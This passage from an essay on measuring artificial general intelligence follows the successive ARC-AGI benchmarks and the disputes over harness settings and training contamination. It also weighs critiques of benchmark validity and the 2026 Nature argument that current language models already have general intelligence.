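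A defender of the list could reply that it was never meant to pick the best definition. Two people who say "Truck AGI" and "Book AGI" will notice that they mean different things, which they might not if both said "AGI". A commenter also wanted Metaculus to run questions that differed only in the definition, so that the same forecasters could see how much their dates depended on it. Comparing definitions in these ways is useful, but the labels only help if people use them, and they do not seem to have caught on.

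### Should anyone aim at a draft?

Another commenter was working on a single scale for AGI, on which Gato might score 3.5 and the average human 8.7. The scale would have to allow for people gaming any one fixed test. Someone replied that Goodhart's law would apply to a compound score too, because people would aim at it as well.

Metaculus's plan to change the tasks each year would reduce what developers gain from tuning a system to the current ones. Developers could still prepare for the general type of task, so the organisers would also have to introduce new types without warning.

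Rohrer took the opposite view and wanted researchers to aim at the benchmark. He suggested that they might not need to agree on a final goal, because one would emerge from each group's efforts to raise its score. He admitted that this would take "a good deal of confidence in the benchmark", which is hard to reconcile with offering a straw man. A provisional test is more useful for finding out what people mean by AGI than for deciding what they should build.

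Some people worried that a test would help AI developers too much. When Metaculus asked for feedback on its annual event, one commenter replied that "humans are good at making numbers go up" and that a highly publicised benchmark might speed up AI. At least three other people connected with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, shared this concern, though none was confident about it. Metaculus called the concern valid and thought it should not go ahead without carefully considering the consequences, probably with the help of forecasts, and consulting several disinterested parties.

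Rohrer expected the same effect and welcomed it. He hoped that a good benchmark would "greatly accelerate progress", and pointed to the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, and to the US government's races for driverless cars. The two sides agree that a prominent target attracts effort but disagree about whether faster progress is good.

One more benchmark would probably do little to speed up AI progress now, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their systems. The objection that a test gives developers a target applies at least as much to finished tests as to drafts, since a better test makes a better target. This is a reason to publicise tests less, rather than to delay them until they are right. But a test that few people hear about will attract few critics, and researchers publish drafts mainly to get criticism.

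Another commenter saw publicity as the main benefit, because the event could act as a fire alarm that told people when to respond to AGI. A provisional test has a weakness for that purpose, because people who do not want to respond can say that the test was only a draft.

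## What followed when the ARC-AGI tests were passed

Chollet and his colleagues have had to replace their AGI test more often than most designers of such tests. AI systems took about five years to reach the target score on ARC-AGI-1, less than two years on ARC-AGI-2 and under six months on ARC-AGI-3. Each time, people disagreed about what the systems had achieved, and Chollet's group started work on a harder test.

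### Five years of ARC-AGI-1

The first public competition on Chollet's puzzles, in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles. It had a library of hand-written operations on grids and tried combinations of them until one worked, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Most competitors used some version of this method for the next three years, and by early 2024 the record was still about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

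Language models did even worse. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers increased their scale more than 10,000-fold, but scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the puzzles measured something that scale alone did not provide.

After scores had stalled, competitors raised them in 2024 with test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on the examples in a puzzle before answering it. The winning team scored 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but did not publish its code, so it could not win a prize.

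In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The second score was above the competition's 85% target, though o3 was not a competition entry. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, and the version it later released was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

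The Foundation maintains that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to show precisely when AI reasoning arrived. It is hard to verify that no other benchmark did so, but the timing is consistent with the claim, and in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on these puzzles if they could not reason before answering.

### ARC-AGI-2 goes from 1% to 91%

AI models scored close to zero on the harder puzzles released in March 2025. eWeek reported that the Foundation's human panel averaged 60%, at a cost of $17 per puzzle. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 per puzzle, and the smaller o3-mini-high scored 0%.

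A team from the chip company Nvidia won that year's competition with a score of 24%. It used a fairly small language model, trained on artificially generated puzzles, and spent only $0.20 per puzzle. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. Commercial models, which aren't subject to the competition's tight computing limits, were doing better by then. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, told Fast Company that the top scores had reached 40–50% by December 2025.

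A year later the test was close to saturated. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private puzzles in the 2026 competition and that three other teams also passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. Chen would have won the grand prize under the old rule, but under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the best entry would have received it whatever its score, because this was the last year for these puzzles.

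Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot send the puzzles to a large commercial model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the top entries, in which several copies of an open-source language model independently write and test programs for transforming the grid. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many small design and training choices rather than any single discovery.

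Much simpler systems also did surprisingly well. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, higher than the previous year's winning score. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Neither system is close to being an AGI, so a score that led the field in 2025 does not require general intelligence.

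### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

The Foundation had tried out ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025 with a 30-day competition on a few early games. The winner, a small neural network that learned which actions change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It explored as widely as possible to find a winning combination by chance. When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, with stronger safeguards against lucky play, the leading commercial models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

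ARC Prize now tests some models in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter also lets a model use features its developer built for long conversations. The table shows scores on the semi-private games, which commercial developers are not supposed to have seen.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
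|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September result was the turning point. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, wrote on OpenAI's launch page that this was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The result was at least human parity by the Foundation's definition of beating ARC-AGI-3, although that definition covers all the private games and commercial models play only half of them.

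"Parity" may understate a score of 100%, which is well above what a typical person achieves. The human baseline excludes everyone who got stuck on a level, and the scoring formula squares any shortfall. OpenAI estimated from records of human play that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

The AI was still expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also estimates a human cost of 0.067 cents per game, based on the electricity a brain would use. Comparing that figure with the price of a company's model is unfair, because the price presumably also covers chips, staff and profit.

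The competition entries cost less and scored nearly as high. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard after nine hours on a single graphics card. As it plays, it records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can reread later.

### Two settings that tripled a score

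The large differences between the two columns in the table go back to a dispute about GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why the model had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness that ARC Prize used.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the model had at most about 42 frames to work from, and some levels take far more moves than that.

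OpenAI changed both features and ran the 25 public games again. The model now kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of losing it (OpenAI calls this compaction). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two changes on the score, not the effect of each.

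OpenAI also ran this test itself, on games that ARC Prize refuses to use for official scores because developers can prepare for them. To show this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 games just by replaying human moves. But preparation cannot explain OpenAI's result, because the model and the games were the same in both runs.

Chollet largely accepted the criticism. In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that this could put models from different companies on unequal terms, but thought it acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

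In the same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported a score of 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games. They used the software described earlier, which writes a program to imitate each game. They also gave the model a second, more expensive attempt at any game on which it scored below 80, and kept the better result. Even so, the same model had now scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games. Under Chollet's rule, the 38% is legitimate but the 95% is not, because Zeng and colleagues designed their software for this benchmark.

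### Why could a model that proved a conjecture not play a simple game?

OpenAI was puzzled by the 7.8% partly because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem that had been open for decades. The conjecture holds that every network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The model had also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. It seems odd that such a system would lose to members of the public at games that take most of them a few minutes.

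The harness partly explains why models that can write proofs did poorly at the games. A model can work through a proof in one long stretch of reasoning before writing it down. In the games, the model had to start reasoning again after each action, and the harness deleted its earlier reasoning. A person would probably also do poorly if they forgot their reasoning after every key press.

But the harness cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% even with its memory restored, compared with about 48% for the average tester. The Foundation had suggested another reason in its ARC-AGI-3 paper, arguing that reasoning models do well in a domain if their training gave them enough knowledge of it and they could get exact feedback on whether their answers were right. Mathematics meets both conditions, but an unfamiliar game does not, because the player does not know what counts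 as winning.

This account fits the results up to July 2026 better than the later ones. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games only weeks afterwards. If reasoning depended on domain knowledge, either that dependence had weakened a lot or the model had acquired knowledge that carried over to new games. ARC Prize noticed that Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This looks a lot like what a mathematician does with an unfamiliar problem.

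### A model or a whole system?

ARC Prize changed its policy after the dispute. In March it had announced it would not use a harness for official scores, arguing that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". By September it was publishing two scores for GPT-6 Astra and labelling the conditions for each.

Newspapers and rival companies could then choose whichever number they liked. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, complains that the widely repeated comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard setup. Constantin also points out that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter.

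The "none" result makes it unclear why the adapter helps so much. With the same setting, the model scored 35.2% in the Standard harness. If "none" turned off private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, and most of the improvement must have come from how it handled the record of the game. ARC Prize does not separate the effect of preserving reasoning from the effect of handling the record differently.

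However, Constantin's headline goes too far. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so most of the progress over those two months did not depend on the adapter. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the two features that the adapter gives Astra, Sol scored 38.3% on the easy public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. Astra's 99.9% therefore came from both the harness and the model.

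Of the two scores, ARC Prize prefers the one from the Standard harness for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That belief is doubtful, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and nobody has measured how well people play without that ability.

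Researchers could find out by having strangers play the game as a relay, with each player making one move, writing a note for the next player and leaving. If the relay scored 60%, a score of 62.7% would be human level in the Standard harness. Until someone runs an experiment like this, the 100% mark in that column has no human baseline.

The adapter does not copy the human conditions exactly either, since a computer may keep a more accurate record of old moves than a person can. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize regards this result, unlike those with the adapter, as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no computer to program or even a scratch pad.

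This is a sensible place to draw the line for comparing AI with people, but less so for finding out what AI can do in the world, where computers are available. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind framework, would test the whole system and give people the same tools. For most purposes, the adapter score is the better guide to what customers get, provided nobody compares it with another model's standard score.

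### Green is 3

Another reason for doubt is that although developers cannot train models on ARC Prize's private puzzles, they can train them on millions of similar ones.

The Foundation describes how this could work. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC style and solve them. Another program checks the solutions, which is easy because each puzzle has a definite answer. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions and repeats the process. With enough puzzles, almost any puzzle in the private set will resemble one the model has already solved. A person quoted in a Fast Company article, excerpted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, called this "preemptive brute forcing".

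The Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its best-known evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize gave the model the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying that the numbers stood for colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those numbers stand for in ARC's own files.

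This is almost certainly not a coincidence, because nothing about the number 3 suggests green. Even a model that knew which ten colours were used would have only a 1 in 90 chance of correctly guessing the colours for two numbers.

The colour code is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had some exposure to ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that Google deliberately prepared it for them. Chollet published 800 puzzles in 2019, and people have discussed them online ever since, so a model trained on ordinary web pages could learn the colours without anyone at Google generating practice puzzles. The code also does not show that the model had seen any private puzzles.

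Other developers prepared openly. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and Nvidia's winning team generated its own training puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. The rules allowed both, but a system that has practised on a dense sample of possible puzzles needs to learn very little during the test. By Chollet's definition, the same score indicates less intelligence after more practice, and the published percentages are not adjusted for this.

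It is much less clear whether this also happened with ARC-AGI-3. The designers tried to prevent it by making the private games different in kind from the public ones, so that practice on imitations of the public games should help less. But developers had more than five months between the benchmark's release and Astra's launch, and the Foundation had warned that companies might train on large numbers of imitation games. The Foundation wanted to discount such scores "to the extent possible", but it may not be able to discount them by much, because an outsider who can only send requests to a model cannot see what it was trained on. ARC Prize mentions no clue like the colour code in its analysis of Astra.

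### The residual gap

The Foundation says that each version in the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and that this gap is "definitionally a moving target", so the designers have to publish a new version whenever AI catches up.

To a sceptic, this looks like moving the goalposts, because a score of 1% was taken to show that AGI was far away, but when AI scored 100%, the designers announced that AGI was something else. One participant in the forum thread that quoted Fast Company predicted that models would score highly on ARC-AGI-3, believers would declare that AGI was imminent, cynics would scoff, and Chollet would say that the companies had gamed the test and would then release ARC-AGI-4.

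Much of this prediction came true. Forrester, a consultancy, published *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* after Astra's result, and Constantin reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era on the basis of its 99.9% score. But the prediction was wrong about ARC Prize, which did not accuse OpenAI of gaming the test. It called the result "a major milestone worth celebrating" and meaningful progress towards generalization, but said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI.

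ARC Prize has a good reply to the charge because it announced its plans in advance. Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, Chollet and colleagues had written that later versions would concentrate on "shrinking this gap towards zero". When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, they said that saturating it would not prove that anyone had built an AGI. When Astra passed, they set out to change the test but kept their definition of AGI.

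ARC Prize never promised that a pass would mean AGI, but its reply is less convincing about what the scores were for. The Foundation wanted its official leaderboard to help the public "sense how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". If a score of 0.5% showed that AI was far from that point, 99.9% should show that it is close. ARC Prize now stresses that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, but this was equally true in March, when the low scores made headlines.

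### When would the gap be closed?

The idea of a residual gap is meaningful because it could turn out to be wrong. If designers made an honest effort to find tasks that ordinary people can do and AI cannot, and found none, the gap would be closed. ARC Prize has also made at least one prediction that failed. It expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to win the games, and it reported plainly that Astra had proved this wrong.

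The practice would become unfalsifiable if the designers could choose any task on which AI happens to fail, because two different minds will always differ on some task. An examiner who speaks Japanese could keep writing questions forever that are easy for Japanese speakers and impossible for everyone else, but those questions wouldn't measure how intelligent the others are. Dropping the requirement that ordinary people find the tasks easy would have a similar effect, since the test would then measure the gap between AI and experts.

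A subtler problem is that building benchmarks only from tasks that AI fails can hide progress. Suppose designers think of 1,000 tasks that people find easy, and AI fails 900 of them. On a benchmark built from those 900, AI starts at 0%. If a few years later AI fails only 10 out of 1,000, it also starts at 0% on a benchmark built from those 10, even though the gap between AI and people has almost disappeared.

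ARC Prize could avoid this by publishing how many candidate tasks it rejected because AI could already do them. It could also say in advance how long it would search, and with what budget, before concluding that no gap was left. The time each version lasts gives a rough idea of the trend, and it has fallen from five years to under six months. Part of that fall may only reflect companies now devoting more money and attention to the tests.

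### ARC-AGI-4

The next version is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It is supposed to measure an "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize had written in September that it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and the improved version then repeats the process.

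Faisal reports that the mathematics of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, influenced the organisers. They took it as a sign that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has stated them formally. On this view, the remaining work is to come up with the problem or the idea.

A test of invention will be harder to build than its predecessors. A grid puzzle has one right answer and a game has a clear end, but someone has to judge whether an idea is new and good. If people do the judging, the scores will depend on their taste and on what they have read. If a program does it, the designers must specify in advance what a good invention looks like, which leaves less for the system being tested to invent.

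The human baseline may be an even bigger difficulty. Every earlier version used tasks that members of the public could do in a few minutes with no training. Ordinary people do invent things, such as a shortcut at work or a new rule for a children's game, and a test based on such small inventions would keep the comparison fair. But AI may already be good at them. If the designers choose inventions that only a few scientists could make, AI will probably score low again, along with nearly all people.

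## Does a high score show general intelligence?

After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted three words: "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester recounts. Other people have offered both, and their evidence consists largely of test scores. To get from high scores to general intelligence, they need an argument like this:

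1. The tasks in the test are a fair sample of the range that "general" is meant to cover.
2. A system can succeed on them only by using the ability that the test is meant to measure.
3. A system that succeeds on them would also succeed on tasks that nobody tested.
4. Different tests of general intelligence measure the same property, so their results support each other.
5. Therefore, a system with high scores has general intelligence.

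Critics have attacked all four premises. Some objections refute the premise they target, while others show only that it needs more evidence than people usually give.

### A museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises benchmarks that researchers treat as tests of general ability. It compares them to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The puppet Grover visits rooms such as the Tall Hall and the Carrot Room, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The paper sets AGI aside and discusses only general vision and general language understanding, but its argument is even stronger against tests of AGI, which would have to cover both and much more.

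One of their examples is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks meant to test general language understanding. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas and cut the 30 proposals they received to eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. A fair sample would have started instead from some account of what understanding a language involves. The other example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs whose creators wanted to map the entire world of objects. About 45% of its photographs came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India.

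In January 2021, Microsoft announced that one of its models had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can represent everything, and that expanding one would not help. But a dataset's finite size is not in itself the problem, because a small sample can represent a much larger group. A poll of 1,000 people can represent a country of millions because the pollster knows who lives there and can choose people at random. If someone had a complete list of office tasks and drew 500 of them at random, a system that completed 90% of the sample could probably complete between 87% and 93% of the whole list.

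Nobody has such a list for everything a mind can do, and there is no agreement on how much each task should count. The objection therefore defeats the first premise if "general" means every cognitive task, but only weakens it if "general" means a range of tasks that someone can list, such as the jobs on a freelance website.

Even with a fair sample, an average can mislead. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy might be good enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which wild mushrooms to eat. A benchmark that averages the two scores gives a point gained on either task the same weight.

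### How 445 benchmarks chose their tasks

Raji and colleagues argued from two main cases. Bean and colleagues later checked how common such problems are. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The experts recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers.

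| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The low figure for random sampling matters most to the first premise, because a score on questions chosen for convenience is weak evidence of performance on a wider range, however many questions there are. The last figure matters even for simple comparisons. If one model scores 82% on 500 questions and another scores 80%, the difference could easily be luck, and most of these articles gave readers no way to tell.

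Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any data they reuse, check for contamination, use proper statistics, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. Analysing errors is especially useful because it can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model can fail a reasoning question by putting a correct answer in the wrong format.

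They apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and find it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable with treating a high score as evidence of "logical reasoning". Treating it as evidence of general intelligence goes much further beyond what the test covers.

Two experts independently assessed 46 of the review's articles, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and its coverage ends before ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index. It shows that academic designers often fail to defend their tests, but not that the tests are bad.

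### Succeeding without the ability

Even a fair sample of tasks is not enough to show general intelligence if a system can do them in some unintended way. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite research in which models still answered medical benchmark questions accurately when key information was missing. Such a model is presumably relying on some other clue in the question, or on its memory of similar questions.

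Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that a benchmark score combines what a system is capable of with what it has already met in training. Outsiders cannot separate the two because they cannot inspect the training data. A low score may mean only that the system never saw the material, and nobody thinks an adult is unintelligent for failing to answer questions about an unfamiliar subject. A high score may mean only that the system had already seen the material.

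They regard this as a flaw in every test of what a system can currently do. That seems too strong, because a test can itself supply most of what a system needs to learn. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to do this by giving the player an unfamiliar game, although developers may have trained their models on similar ones. To check for stray clues, designers can also remove the key information from a question and see whether the score falls, as it should. These objections defeat the second premise for tests that a system can pass from memory or by using stray clues, but they don't show that every test is like that.

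For some critics, even a high score earned by legitimate means is not enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest call current AI systems "decoys", because researchers may mistake success at particular tasks for evidence of human-like thinking. Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish human-like intelligence, which works the way people's does, from human-level intelligence, which works as well as people's does. A high score is poor evidence of human-like intelligence. Whether it is good evidence of human-level intelligence, which is what most definitions of AGI are about, is a separate question.

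### The case that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence. By this they mean strong performance, rather than superficial engagement, in each of many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

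Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they first ruled out some common requirements. General intelligence does not have to be perfect, cover every task, work like a human mind or exceed human ability, since no individual person would meet the first two requirements or the last. Instead of choosing one decisive test, they then set out a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence:

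| Tier | What a system has to do | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Show basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Win olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters | Met |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people could do it |

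Their main defence of this method is that people judge each other in the same way. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they wrote that people infer understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They think it is unfair to demand more of a machine.

"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" answers several objections by comparing language models to people. It likens the facts that models invent to people's false memories. It answers the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Models also need far more data than children do, but the article argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet would reject the last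 comparison, because he defines intelligence so that the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal.

### Can a cascade be stronger than its tests?

Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who revised their paper after the comment appeared, reply that a cascade has the weaknesses of the tests in it. They argue that if no tier measures general intelligence, combining the tiers cannot establish it.

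Passing several tests can be strong evidence of general intelligence even if passing any one of them is weak evidence. Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass each of three tests 90% of the time, and any other system would pass each of them 30% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent should raise that estimate to 25% after it passes one test, and to 75% after it passes all three if the tests have unrelated flaws.

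If all three tests share a flaw, however, a system that passes one because of that flaw will pass the others too, and three passes are no better evidence than one. The tests in the *Nature* cascade probably do share some flaws. A language model has been trained on a vast number of conversations, olympiad problems and graduate-level questions, which could help it at both of the tiers that Chen and his co-authors consider met. Passing the whole cascade is therefore stronger evidence than passing any single test in it, but weaker than it would be if the tests were independent.

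The tiers also get harder without getting much broader, and a language model that does well at hard problems may still fail at easy tasks. The expert tier includes practical reasoning, but most of its examples are written problems that a model can finish in a single session.

Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, accepts this unevenness but still largely agrees with the comment. He argues that we should count "jagged" expert-level competence across many tasks as general intelligence, and judge a system by what it does rather than what it "is". This is a reasonable use of the words, but it drops the assumption that a system that succeeds at hard tasks will also succeed at easy ones.

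Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, noticed a related inconsistency. Chen and his co-authors start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They call it an anthropocentric bias when critics say that some of those tasks involve moving a body. But the definition refers to human tasks, so asking which ones the system can do is hardly biased.

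### Judging people and judging machines

Several critics dispute the comparison with people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, points out that someone who judges another person's intelligence already knows that person has a human brain. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not after learning that people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin considers using such information good reasoning, not bias.

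Maudlin is right about this, but his point supports testing machines more thoroughly, not ignoring how they behave. He goes further and says, like Block, that no output, however good, could be enough by itself, because an enormous look-up table could produce it. This is a strong objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but a weaker one to using behaviour as evidence. Evidence has to rule out only the likely alternatives, and nobody thinks that a language model is a complete table of conversations.

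Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that people have no alternative explanation for intelligent behaviour in humans, but do have one for language models, which engineers built to predict the next piece of text. He says that establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

No machine that works as its designers intended seems able to meet this standard. By the same standard, a complete account of how neurons produce thought would presumably remove the reason for calling anyone intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also does not explain how it solves a particular problem. Bergen, who co-wrote the original comment, concedes that researchers "do not understand why we were successful".

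*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that developers build language models to produce the signs of thought, so judging the models by those signs is circular. Salvaggio writes that a model that passes a bar exam behaves as if it knows the law but does not necessarily know it. The charge of circularity is fair when developers train a model for a particular test, but it does not apply to every result, because a task they did not prepare for can still expose a model that only looks competent. Salvaggio grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

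Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether photographs had people in them, even photographs they had never seen before, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason abstractly. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but for different reasons. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

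The news study gives good reason to distrust a simple match between ratings. But the researchers found the difference by examining more behaviour, in cases where the evidence was uncertain, so the example supports improving tests rather than abandoning them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the original standards that the *Nature* comment weakens, although that definition measures only the rewards an agent collects, not how the agent works.

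### From tested tasks to untested ones

People who hire a qualified accountant expect her to cope with a client whose records don't look like anything in the exam. That expectation is reasonable because many earlier accountants passed the same exam and then did the job. AI systems have a shorter record, and each new model may differ from the last.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe benchmarks as closed worlds with clear questions and known goals. Outside them, people have to deal with missing information, conflicting aims and rules that change without warning. They conclude that good benchmark results are probably necessary for a claim of AGI but not sufficient. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists structural requirements for general intelligence and reaches a similar conclusion, because the available benchmarks do not assess all of them.

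Some evidence shows that benchmark results can fail to carry over even to very similar tasks. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data. Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out that systems that had mastered ARC-AGI-1 scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format and designers.

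The ARC example is less damaging than it looks, because the designers choose tasks that current AI fails. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded on the private games of ARC-AGI-3. This is some of the best evidence that results can carry over to new tasks, though practice on similar games may have helped.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also use economic evidence. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and find such modest returns hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But productivity also depends on how quickly companies adopt a technology and reorganise around it, so a very capable system could have little effect at first. Some of their other evidence is out of date. They wrote in February 2026, before scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply, that models depended heavily on human help and struggled with long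 tasks.

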